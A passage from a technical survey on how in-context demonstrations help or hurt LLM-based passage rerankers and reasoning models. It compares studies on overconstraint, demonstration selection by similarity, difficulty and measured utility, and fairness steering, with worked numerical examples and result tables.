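The ranking improves if $e$ corrects mistakes in $s_0$, and gets worse if $e$ adds new ones. Suppose the only example pairs the query "how long does opened milk keep" with the passage "Opened milk keeps for seven days", and the model picks up the pattern that relevant passages state a length of time. With invented scores for the lentil query and $\lambda$ = 0.5:

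| Passage | Own judgement $s_0$ | Resemblance $e$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Throw cooked lentils away once they smell sour. | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Dried lentils last for two years in a sealed jar. | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The useless passage about dried lentils now ranks above the partly useful one about smell, as it would for any $\lambda$ above 0.29. If assessors had graded the three passages 3, 1 and 0, this swap would lower nDCG@10 only from 1 to 0.96. Overconstraint could therefore be common and still barely affect an average score.

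### How it differs from label bias and dilution

All three causes could make an extra example useless or harmful, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes the prompt.

| Test | Label bias | Context dilution | Overconstraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the examples with neutral text of equal length | Harm disappears | Harm from length remains | Harm disappears |
| Balance the answers in the examples | Harm shrinks | Little change | Little change |
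| Compare models | Those that copy answers lose most | Small models lose most | Models that already rank well lose most |
| Compare relevant passages | None falls if the bias is equal for all | Any can fall | Those unlike the examples fall |

The most direct test for overconstraint in a ranker would be to group the relevant passages by whether they resemble the example, then check whether those that don't resemble it drop in the ranking while the others rise. Nobody appears to have done this, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and science questions.

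### Examples that models mostly ignore

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested examples that show the working as well as the answer. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH, and open models including Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt beat every few-shot prompt when they scored the answer correctly. Examples had seemed to help because the usual scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, while the zero-shot prompt told the model to put its answer in a box.

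They conclude that the model had mainly learned the output format from the examples. When they blanked out the questions and the working but kept the phrase "So the answer is", some of the benefit remained. When they blanked out that phrase too, accuracy fell back to the uncorrected zero-shot level.

With the corrected scoring, eight examples did about as well as no examples, or worse, under all seven selection methods. Changing the number of examples rarely helped either. On GSM8K, a few settings beat zero-shot by about 0.2%, which is within noise, and on MATH nearly all scored below zero-shot. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, did gain from examples.

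Most of this is evidence that strong models ignore examples, not that examples overconstrain them. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B did as well as it had with the intact text, or slightly better. A model that uses its examples so little can't be much constrained by them. The one exception they mention is an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, which seemed to pick up oversimplified reasoning from the examples.

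The scoring error has a close parallel in ranking. If a pointwise prompt leaves the model likely to begin its answer with a word other than "Yes" or "No", one example can fix the format. Ranking quality would then rise with the first example and stay flat with more, because the format is already fixed, even though the model has learned nothing about relevance. If the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" was already close to one without the example, fixing the format cannot explain the gain.

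### Reasoning examples that do harm

Models that reason at length before answering give better evidence for overconstraint. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong open reasoning model. The models answered questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition. The examples in each prompt were similar problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

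Adding examples lowered accuracy for all five models on both tests, and adding more lowered it further. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are rough, but accuracy fell in every case. Poor examples cannot explain the drop, and neither can an unfamiliar style, since two of the models had been trained on solutions in this style.

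Wang and colleagues diagnose two failures. In one, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies its steps. They illustrate this with a question about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The in-context example also used the digits 1 to 8, and split them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18.

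That conclusion is correct. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, which is impossible because four different digits add up to at least 10. The reasoning may have been copied, but it did not produce a wrong result.

The other failure is that the model does not transfer a useful method, though the illustration here fits overconstraint better. The task was to find ways to seat people on 16 chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The model instead applied the stricter rule from its example, that no two people may sit next to each other, and so solved a narrower problem.

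To locate the harm, Wang and colleagues split the work into two stages. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $D$ the examples:

$$p(y,z\mid x,D)=p(z\mid x,D)\;p(y\mid x,z,D)$$

Wang and colleagues let the model reason with the example in view, then removed the example before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy was higher than with the example present throughout, but lower than with no example. So some of the harm occurs during reasoning and some when the model writes its answer. Prompt length may also contribute. DeepSeek-R1's solutions are long, and they were not compared with neutral text of equal length.

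Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), hides the example during the reasoning as well. The model first writes a comparison of the example with the new question, then notes which methods carry over, and solves the question from those notes alone. A longer version, I2S+, also has the model criticise and revise its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes a simple alternative without examples, which takes the most frequent of 3 or 32 answers from the model.

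| Test | Model | One answer | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
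| GPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

I2S removes the harm, since it beats a single answer without examples in every row, but it is much less clear that the examples become useful. I2S processes the question three times. A vote of three answers takes about as much computation by that count, and it comes within 0.2 points of I2S on GPQA and within 3 points on AIME. The vote of 32 beats I2S+ in four of the six rows.

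### Copying the length of the reasoning

An example may also set how long the model reasons. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares an open base model, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, with other base models. On 500 problems from MATH, longer example solutions generally raised the models' scores. Yandex says examples can restrict how long a model reasons on harder problems, so it ran those tests without any, but it does not measure the restriction. Without examples, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse than the other base models, so removing examples is not safe for every model.

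These observations suggest that an example's length acts as a target. This helps a model that would otherwise stop too early and hurts one that needs to write more than the example contains.

Examples can also lower accuracy on very easy tasks. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to name the winner of a penalty shootout under stated rules, some of them odd, such as a point for every miss. Adding three correctly solved shootouts under the same rules to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 0.946 to 0.818.

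Part of this drop comes from how the questions were chosen. Albright and colleagues drew both the examples and the questions to be solved from the half that the fewest models had answered correctly. Even if that half contained every zero-shot error, zero-shot accuracy on it would be 0.892, so harder questions explain at most 0.054 of the 0.128 drop. They also can't explain the result for the two reasoning models, which made no mistakes without examples and fell to about 0.95 with them. Albright and colleagues do not know the cause. Besides overconstraint, it could be label bias towards the winners in the examples.

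### Tasks that the examples define

In mathematics the question already contains everything the model needs, so examples add little. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the question alone is not enough. The names of fruits sit on the squares of a hidden grid. The prompt lists fruits in the order that a random walk over the grid visits them, then gives a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", that lie two steps apart in one direction. The model must apply the same move to a new fruit. Words could not specify the direction, because "right" changes its meaning when the grid is rotated or mirrored.

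Each demonstration was a complete solved problem with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy an answer. For Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose above the zero-shot level on all five grid shapes, and the gains levelled off towards 32 demonstrations. In all, demonstrations improved the predictions of nine models from seven families.

Matsutani and colleagues could recover the grid from the models' internal vectors equally well with and without demonstrations. When they erased this information, accuracy fell more with few-shot prompts. The demonstrations had apparently led the models to use something they already represented, which is close to the opposite of overconstraint. Scores also rose on visual puzzles, web navigation and the board game Othello. However, the puzzle score was the share of correct pixels, and copying the input unchanged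 scores 51% or 57%, depending on the version.

Narrowing can help when the wording of the instruction is unreliable. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 12 wordings of each question and measured how often, in a pair of wordings, one led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If 9 of the 12 wordings succeed on a question, 9 × 3 = 27 of the 66 possible pairs differ in this way, a sensitivity of 0.41. The researchers tested four Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 110 billion parameters with zero to seven examples. Examples lowered every model's sensitivity, and the first example lowered it most.

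On a set of school science questions, adding examples made the model less sensitive to prompt wording but did not improve accuracy much. If the wordings agree more often while average accuracy stays the same, the model must be getting some questions right under more wordings and others wrong under more wordings. In that case, the examples protect against a bad instruction but also remove some of the benefit of a good one.

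### What an example teaches about relevance

Relevance lies between these cases because a strong model knows the word's ordinary meaning, but each collection also has its own rules for what counts as relevant. In FEVER, a passage that refutes a claim counts as relevant, which a model might not guess from the instruction "Is the passage relevant to the claim?". An example with a refuting passage and the answer "Yes" would convey this rule. In a web-search prompt, the same example could make the model favour passages that contradict the query without good reason.

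Classification results suggest that examples help more with such matters of convention. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples raised Qwen3-8B's score by 10 to 17 points on sarcasm detection and another subjective task when the model answered directly. Its score fell by 4.27 points when the task was to sort questions by type, which the paper attributes to possible overfitting to the examples. Larger models gained less.

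Human assessors also differ in what they count as relevant. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model for each query, deliberately overfitting it to the judgements of the one person who had assessed that query. They also put eight of the judgements, four relevant and four not, into the prompts of five large language models, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o. The small models were more reliable judges, but needed about 128 judgements per query. A narrow standard is an advantage here because the model applies it only to the query it came from. A reranker's examples usually come from other queries, judged by other people, so a narrow standard learned from them may not fit the query being ranked.

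Sinhababu and colleagues came closest to testing overconstraint in ranking in 2024, when they tried a variant of their pairwise example that kept the query and the relevant passage but left out the irrelevant one. The table gives nDCG@10 for Zephyr, with the example's query chosen by shared words or by similar meaning.

| Example in the prompt | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.578 |
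| Relevant passage only, shared words | 0.639 | 0.625 |
| Relevant passage only, similar meaning | 0.614 | 0.602 |
| Relevant and irrelevant passage, shared words | 0.674 | 0.646 |
| Relevant and irrelevant passage, similar meaning | 0.679 | 0.648 |

On the 2019 queries, showing only the relevant passage in the example lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.614 when the example's query was similar in meaning to the test query. Neither of the other two causes explains this drop well, because an example with one passage has no choice between "1" and "2" for the model to copy, and the prompt is shorter than the normal one-shot prompt, which scored higher. Overconstraint would explain the drop if the model treated the passage as a pattern for relevance and had no counterexample to show the pattern's limits.

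The choice of query offers a little more support. Examples with similar meaning scored 0.023 to 0.025 lower than examples with shared words when they contained only the relevant passage, but slightly higher when they also contained an irrelevant one. This resembles semantic misleading, where an example closer in meaning influences the model more.

The evidence that relevant-only examples hurt ranking is still weak, because both kinds beat the zero-shot prompt on the 2020 queries. Averaged over the two query sets, the similar-meaning kind scored 0.608, against 0.610 with no example. Relevant-only examples also don't show the comparison the model has to make, so they may do worse than normal examples partly because that format is missing.

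One of Sinhababu and colleagues' examples shows that a demonstration can also set a looser standard of relevance. For the user's query "Is CDG airport in main Paris?", the example query was "Which airport in Paris is closest to the city". The example's supposedly relevant passage gives the airport's land area and the reasons for choosing the site, but not its distance from the city. Zephyr still moved the right passage for the user's query from rank 16 to rank 1, perhaps because the example was about the same airport.

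Adding a second example to a prompt does not always improve the results. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025), GPT-3.5 labelled passages for relevance, and its labels agreed best with human labels when the prompt had one example. On one of the two collections, the ranking of search systems based on GPT-3.5's labels correlated with the ranking based on human labels at 0.852 with no example, 0.862 with one and 0.825 with two. These differences are small, and the paper does not separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their content.

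Researchers can also state a collection's relevance standard in words, so the model has less to infer from a single example. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that structured descriptions of what the searcher wants can bring GPT-OSS-120B's grades closer to human grades on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025), which reranks results for queries that need reasoning, adds relevance criteria for each task to a listwise prompt.

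### Rerankers that reason

Nobody appears to have published a test of demonstrations in a reranker that reasons before it answers, although, given the results on AIME and GPQA, demonstrations seem most likely to do harm there. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes two reasoning rerankers that work by prompting alone. InsertRank adds BM25 scores to the prompt, and JudgeRank breaks the task into steps such as analysing the query and then the document. Neither description mentions demonstrations.

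How much an example could hurt by shortening the reasoning depends on whether a reranker needs long reasoning, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not substantially improve listwise reranking, in tests that included the TREC web-search queries. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) found steady gains from more reasoning with OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models. When the smaller one reranked 50 candidates, medium reasoning effort raised nDCG@5, the same measure for the top five results, by 4 points out of 100. Its queries were complex questions for search agents, and it notes that the simpler queries agents write for themselves need less effort. An example with brief reasoning would therefore probably do little harm in ordinary web search and more on difficult queries.

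## Methods for choosing demonstrations

Whether a demonstration helps or hurts depends on its content, so a few-shot reranker needs a rule for choosing demonstrations. MS MARCO has about 503,000 training queries to draw from, and a prompt usually holds one to four demonstrations. The reranker can use one fixed set for all queries, which takes the least compute, or choose new demonstrations for each query or each passage. Choosing for each passage takes the most compute and can bias the model toward different labels for different passages.

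### Demonstrations with similar queries

An obvious candidate is a solved case that resembles the user's query. Sinhababu and colleagues built their 2024 pairwise ranker on this idea. For each user query, the program takes three steps:

1. It searches the MS MARCO training queries for the ten closest to the user's query, using either BM25 or vectors from BERT, an early Google language model.
2. It picks one of the ten at random.
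3. It turns that query into a pairwise demonstration of the kind described earlier, with a relevant passage and a hard negative from ranks 100 to 200 of BM25's results.

The random pick allows for the possibility that the closest query does not make the best example. In practice, the choice had little effect on ranking quality. Over five runs with Zephyr, the standard deviation of nDCG@10 was between 0.0005 and 0.0077. The method also takes little extra compute, because it adds one search over short texts per user query, and all comparisons for that query share the same example.

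Sinhababu and colleagues measured the similarity of two queries by their shared words:

$$J(Q,Q')=\frac{|Q\cap Q'|}{|Q\cup Q'|}$$

"How long do cooked lentils keep" and "how long do cooked beans last" share four of eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity $J$ is 0.5. A fixed example used for every query had an average overlap of 0.04 with the TREC 2019 queries and 0.03 with the 2020 queries. Examples chosen by BM25 averaged 0.27 and 0.24, and those chosen by BERT averaged 0.35 and 0.37.

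The fixed example is a baseline for the gain from having any example. On TREC 2019, it raised Zephyr's nDCG@10 by 0.028 and the BERT-chosen example raised it by 0.037, so similarity accounted for only about a quarter of the gain. On TREC 2020, the gains were 0.022 and 0.070, so similarity accounted for over two thirds.

Similar queries are harder to find when the user's subject differs from that of the training queries. For the Covid-19 and scientific-claims sets, the overlap with the chosen MS MARCO queries fell to between 0.07 and 0.13. On these sets, BM25 chose slightly better examples than BERT (0.679 against 0.675 on Covid-19, and 0.699 against 0.688 on scientific claims). In web search, queries with higher overlap tended to gain more, but this relationship was weak on the other two subjects.

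The hard negative contributes a lot, since leaving it out lowered Zephyr's scores by between 0.021 and 0.065 in the relevant-only test described earlier. Taking it from ranks 100 to 200 looks like a compromise, because a passage near the top of BM25's results may be a good answer that nobody labelled, and a random passage would be too easy to reject. The paper reports no other range, so it is unclear how much the exact ranks matter.

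### Demonstrations that the model finds difficult

Drozdov and colleagues proposed a different rule for their query-likelihood ranker, which is to show the model the training examples it finds hardest. They measure the difficulty of a demonstration $z$, with query $q^{(z)}$ and relevant passage $d^{(z)}$, by

$$\text{DQL}(z)=\frac{1}{|q^{(z)}|}\log P\big(q^{(z)}\mid d^{(z)}\big)$$

and choose the demonstrations with the lowest values. A three-token query whose tokens have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% scores −0.80. If the first token has a probability of only 5%, the score is −1.26, so that example is harder. Dividing by the length matters here because each demonstration has its own query, and without the division long queries would tend to look hardest.

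The idea of using hard examples comes from training. When a model trains on a token to which it gave probability $p$, the gradient of its loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$. The gradient is therefore almost ten times as large for a token at 5% as for one at 90%. Prompting changes no parameters, but some theories treat in-context learning as similar to a small amount of training, and Drozdov and colleagues hoped that models would also learn more from hard examples in a prompt.

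Their first test supported this, with a correlation of 0.26 between difficulty and nDCG@10 on TREC 2020 among 100 random demonstrations. The correlation was statistically significant but explained only about 7% of the variation. The hardest demonstration gave an nDCG@10 of 0.641, compared with an average of 0.628. When they sampled from the whole training set, harder examples again gave better rankings with Flan-T5-XXL, but the trend was weaker with Flan-T5-XL.

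Selecting difficult examples also selects mislabelled ones, because a query is improbable given a passage that doesn't answer it. Drozdov and colleagues therefore checked the 30 hardest candidates by hand and removed mislabelled examples and duplicates. They removed none for MS MARCO but 17 for FEVER, where cutting long passages to fit the prompt had sometimes removed the evidence. The method needs no labelled validation set, but a person has to check the examples it selects.

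The next table compares the ranking quality of Flan-T5-XXL when its prompt includes the hardest example with its quality when the prompt includes ten random ones. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the Quora task is to find duplicate questions.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Ten random examples: mean | Ten random examples: range | Hardest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.609–0.628 | 0.627 |
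| TREC 2020 | 0.603 | 0.628 | 0.622–0.635 | 0.640 |
| Financial questions | 0.429 | 0.486 | 0.481–0.489 | 0.476 |
| SciFact | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.750–0.762 | 0.743 |
| BioASQ | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.553–0.560 | 0.554 |
| FEVER | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.776–0.819 | 0.776 |
| HotpotQA | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.716–0.723 | 0.741 |
| Natural Questions | 0.449 | 0.493 | 0.486–0.497 | 0.485 |
| Quora | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.838–0.851 | 0.853 |
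| Average | 0.636 | 0.657 | | 0.655 |

On average, the hardest example did no better than a random one. If it were no different from the ten random examples, it would come first on about one set in eleven and last equally often. It came first on three of the nine sets and last on four, though on FEVER the margin was tiny. Choosing by difficulty therefore seems to pick unusual examples, which help on some collections and hurt on others. Wrong or odd labels may be part of the reason, since choosing the hardest example did well on MS MARCO and Quora, which needed the least filtering. HotpotQA does not fit this explanation, because Drozdov and colleagues skipped four candidates there and the hardest example still won clearly.

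Choosing several demonstrations raises another problem, because an example that is hard on its own may become easy once the model has read a similar one. The conditional version scores a whole list:

$$\text{CDQL}(z_1,\dots,z_K)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|q^{(z_i)}|}\log P\big(q^{(z_i)}\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},d^{(z_i)}\big)$$

Drozdov and colleagues took the 30 hardest demonstrations, removed those with wrong labels, and scored every ordered list of four. With all 30 candidates, there would be 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 = 657,720 lists, which is feasible to score only because the same list is then used for every query. The list chosen this way beat the four individually hardest demonstrations on TREC 2020 with Flan-T5-XXL, but gained only 0.001 on TREC 2019. Drozdov and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

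### Choosing by measured effect

Similarity and difficulty are both stand-ins for usefulness. Liu and colleagues measure usefulness directly in DemoRank, and then train two small models to predict it. Take a training input $I$, which is a query and a passage with a known correct label $y$. Flan-T5-XL reads a candidate demonstration $z$ before the input, and the candidate's score is the probability of the correct label:

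$$f(z,I)=\frac{\Pr(y\mid T,z,I)}{\Pr(\text{Yes}\mid T,z,I)+\Pr(\text{No}\mid T,z,I)}$$

Here $T$ is the task description. If the passage is relevant and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "Yes" and 20% to "No" given $z$, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The candidate pool has equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages.

One of the small models is a retriever, which turns inputs and demonstrations into vectors. For each training input, Flan-T5-XL scores 50 candidate demonstrations, 25 found by BM25 and 25 chosen at random. The retriever learns to put the input closest to the candidates with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues include the random ones because a demonstration's similarity to the input does not directly determine how useful it is.

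Scores for single demonstrations ignore how demonstrations work together. Two excellent examples may teach the same thing, while two with different queries and opposite labels could convey more about relevance. DemoRank's other small model, a reranker for demonstrations, therefore picks each one in view of those already chosen. Its training data would ideally contain the best ordered list for each input, but there are

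$$50\times49\times48=117{,}600$$

ordered lists of three from 50 candidates, and Flan-T5-XL would have to score them all. DemoRank builds the list greedily instead. It scores all 50 candidates alone, keeps one, scores the other 49 together with it, keeps another, and scores the remaining 48. That takes 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 scorings, 800 times fewer.

DemoRank draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's rank, so the best has a 63% chance, the second 23% and the third 9%. The demonstration reranker therefore also learns to extend lists that begin with mediocre demonstrations. It reads the input and a list of demonstrations together, and it trains on pairs of lists that differ only in their last demonstration. A greedy search can still miss two demonstrations that work well only together.

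Training and search both take a lot of computation. With 197 scorings per input and two inputs per training query, 500,000 queries would require about 197 million runs of Flan-T5-XL. At search time, the retriever returns 30 demonstrations for each query and passage, and the demonstration reranker needs 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 scorings to pick three. For 100 passages, that makes 8,700 scorings by the small model, in addition to the 100 calls that rank the passages.

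The table gives nDCG@10 for Flan-T5-XL with three demonstrations. BM25, Sentence-BERT and E5 choose demonstrations by similarity, the last two with embeddings.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Difficulty | BM25 | Sentence-BERT | E5 | DemoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.602 | 0.632 | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.670 |
| Natural Questions | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.523 |
| FEVER | 0.389 | 0.390 | 0.402 | 0.368 | 0.397 | 0.484 |
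| TREC 2019 | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.678 |
| TREC 2020 | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.651 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| MS MARCO | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| Average | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.563 |

DemoRank scores highest on every dataset, but about two thirds of its total gain over the zero-shot prompt comes from HotpotQA and FEVER, where zero-shot reranking made BM25's order worse. With demonstrations, the model beats BM25's 0.633 on HotpotQA but remains far below BM25's 0.651 on FEVER. The scoring method may matter more than the examples on FEVER. When Drozdov and colleagues used query likelihood, zero-shot Flan-T5-XL fell only 0.07 below BM25 and Flan-T5-XXL beat it by 0.03. BM25's score differs between the two papers, however, so their set-ups are not identical.

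Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, averaging the results over FEVER, Natural Questions and TREC 2019. E5 alone scored 0.519, and the retriever trained on the model's own scores reached 0.546, the largest gain. Adding a reranker that judged each demonstration separately raised the score to 0.552, and letting it consider the demonstrations already chosen raised it to 0.562.

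The trained selector also works with other models and subjects. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.408 to 0.479 over the same three sets, although FEVER accounted for 84% of the gain. A version trained on MS MARCO improved zero-shot ranking on all seven BEIR tasks Liu and colleagues tried, by 0.012 on average.

The same data could train a ranker directly. With 500,000 training queries, a 220-million-parameter T5 ranker scored 0.401 on MS MARCO, against DemoRank's 0.353. With 20,000 queries, DemoRank scored higher, at 0.350 against 0.298. Trained rankers have since improved. On the two TREC sets, DemoRank scores 0.678 and 0.668 with a 3-billion-parameter model. *DecisionRank* (2026) starts from BM25 lists with the same scores as DemoRank's on those sets. The smallest Qwen3-Reranker, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 0.694 and 0.636 there, and the 4-billion-parameter version scores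 0.735 and 0.690. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger general model, also scores higher than DemoRank without any fine-tuning for ranking, at 0.719 and 0.687 in *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026).

### Why the studies disagree about similarity

Drozdov et al. found almost no link between similarity and ranking quality, while Liu et al. and Sinhababu et al. found that similar queries helped. Much of this conflict probably arises because the papers compared different things.

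Drozdov and colleagues checked, for each TREC 2020 query, whether those of their 100 random demonstrations that were more similar to the query led to better passage rankings. The correlation was significant only 5% of the time, which is what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. But 100 random draws from about 503,000 queries have only a 0.2% chance of including one of the ten closest to a given query, so nearly all of the demonstrations were unrelated to the user's query. The test shows that small differences in similarity among unrelated examples don't matter, but it doesn't show whether a very similar example would help.

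The similarity measure may also matter. Drozdov and colleagues used an embedding model from 2018. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, examples chosen with Sentence-BERT gave worse results than no examples, while those chosen with BM25 and E5 helped.

Sinhababu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used the same two TREC sets, so the effects of differences in ranking method and model can be checked there. The table shows how much nDCG@10 changed when demonstrations were chosen with BM25 rather than fixed or picked at random.

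| Ranking method | Model | Examples | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Zephyr | 1 | +0.005 | +0.046 |
| Setwise | Zephyr | 1 | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Pointwise | Zephyr | 1 | +0.029 | +0.011 |
| Pairwise | Flan-T5-XL | 1 | +0.010 | +0.009 |
| Pointwise | Flan-T5-XL | 3 | −0.005 | +0.010 |

Nine of the ten changes are positive, and the average change is 0.014. The average is 0.020 for Zephyr and 0.006 for Flan-T5-XL, so the gain seems to depend on the model. No ranking method benefits consistently more than the others. The dataset also matters: in Liu and colleagues' results, demonstrations chosen with BM25 beat random ones by 0.038 on HotpotQA but by only 0.003 on MS MARCO.

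Differences of 0.01 are also close to the smallest these test sets can detect. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tests models that return probabilities for a set of options. Its best system scores 0.771 on TREC 2019 and 0.761 on TREC 2020, and its lead over one commercial reranker was 0.024, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.049 over the 97 queries. Two prompts for the same model should differ less from query to query than two unrelated systems do, so the interval for a change of demonstrations would be narrower, but probably still too wide to distinguish a difference of 0.006 from zero.

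The two papers that disagree about choosing difficult examples both found them about as useful as random ones. Drozdov and colleagues' hardest examples beat the zero-shot prompt by 0.019 but did not beat random examples. In Liu and colleagues' test, difficulty selection matched the zero-shot prompt (0.5217 against 0.5219) and beat random examples by only 0.002. The papers still differ on whether random examples help at all, which may depend on the scoring method.

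Liu and colleagues also had to adapt the rule for Yes-or-No scoring, so they chose the demonstrations whose correct label the model gave the lowest probability. Such examples are likely to include labelling errors, and Liu and colleagues do not mention removing any by hand in their description of the method. None of the three papers tested the ten closest queries with query likelihood, which would be the most direct test of the disagreement.

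### Example rankings for variety and fairness

In 2025, Sinhababu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini example rankings meant to balance two groups fairly and include a variety of topics. In Touché, a debate collection, the groups were arguments for and against a position. In TREC's 2022 fairness set, they were men and women.

The program finds the three training queries most similar to the user's and keeps the one whose search results come closest to a target mix, such as equal shares for all topics. It divides those results into groups and fills the example ranking from the top. At each rank, it adds the best remaining passage of whichever group brings the mix so far closest to the target, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

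$$\text{KL}(\tau\,\|\,h)=\sum_i \tau_i\log\frac{\tau_i}{h_i}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the target share of group $i$, and $h_i$ is its share among the passages ranked so far. Suppose the target is 60% "for" passages and 40% "against" passages, and the first two ranks hold one of each. Adding another "for" passage gives shares of 67% and 33% and a divergence of 0.010. Adding an "against" passage gives a divergence of 0.148, so the program adds the "for" passage. Within each group the passages keep the search system's order, so the method needs no relevance judgements.

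The table compares GPT-4o-mini with and without one such example, whose query was chosen by word matching. Variety is measured by nDCG@10 with no credit for repeated topics, and fairness by a score from 0 to 1 for how well the mix near the top matches the target.

| Goal and test set | First stage | Without example | With example | Change in ordinary nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, TREC 2019 | BM25 | 0.676 | 0.714 | +0.015 |
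| Variety, TREC 2019 | ColBERT | 0.685 | 0.689 | −0.010 |
| Variety, TREC 2020 | BM25 | 0.704 | 0.723 | +0.002 |
| Variety, TREC 2020 | ColBERT | 0.684 | 0.713 | +0.020 |
| Fairness, Touché | BM25 | 0.538 | 0.580 | +0.002 |
| Fairness, Touché | ColBERT | 0.220 | 0.260 | +0.001 |
| Fairness, TREC 2022 | BM25 | 0.549 | 0.570 | +0.001 |
| Fairness, TREC 2022 | ColBERT | 0.206 | 0.227 | +0.012 |

The target measure improved in all eight cases, by 0.027 on average, and relevance barely changed. The paper's headline fairness gain of 20.6% is relative to BM25's ranking (0.481 on Touché). The gain over the same model without an example is 7.9%.

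A written instruction to rank by topical diversity worked less well. It lowered ordinary nDCG@10 in all four web-search tests, by 0.047 on average, and improved diversity in only two. The content of the examples also mattered. On the fairness sets, the fairness score never rose by more than 0.001 with examples that had a reversed mix, examples in relevance order, or the same example for every query.

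The steering did not work on every model. With Llama-3.1-70B, the example lowered the fairness score in all four tests and the variety score in three of four. Sinhababu and colleagues suggest that examples add little when a model's rankings are already varied, but that would not explain why the scores fell. System designers would need to test an example ranking on their own model before relying on it.

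### Ideas from other tasks

Recent selection methods mostly come from classification, translation and reasoning. One idea is to ask whether a demonstration improves on having none, which DemoRank's score does not do. Hashimoto, Raman and Bendersky (2023), in *Take One Step at a Time to Know Incremental Utility of Demonstration*, compared the score $u$ with a demonstration to the zero-shot score $u_0$:

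$$r=\frac{u-u_0}{\max(u,u_0)^{\ell}}$$

With $\ell=0$, a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.1. With $\ell=0.8$, the value that generally worked best, the rise from 0.9 to 1.0 counts as 0.1 and the rise from 0 to 0.1 counts as 0.63. Training a selector on these values raised the score by 8.8 points on a task of sorting sexist texts into four classes, but changed the other classification results by less than one point. Hashimoto and colleagues also found that some of the ten most similar examples made the model's answer worse.

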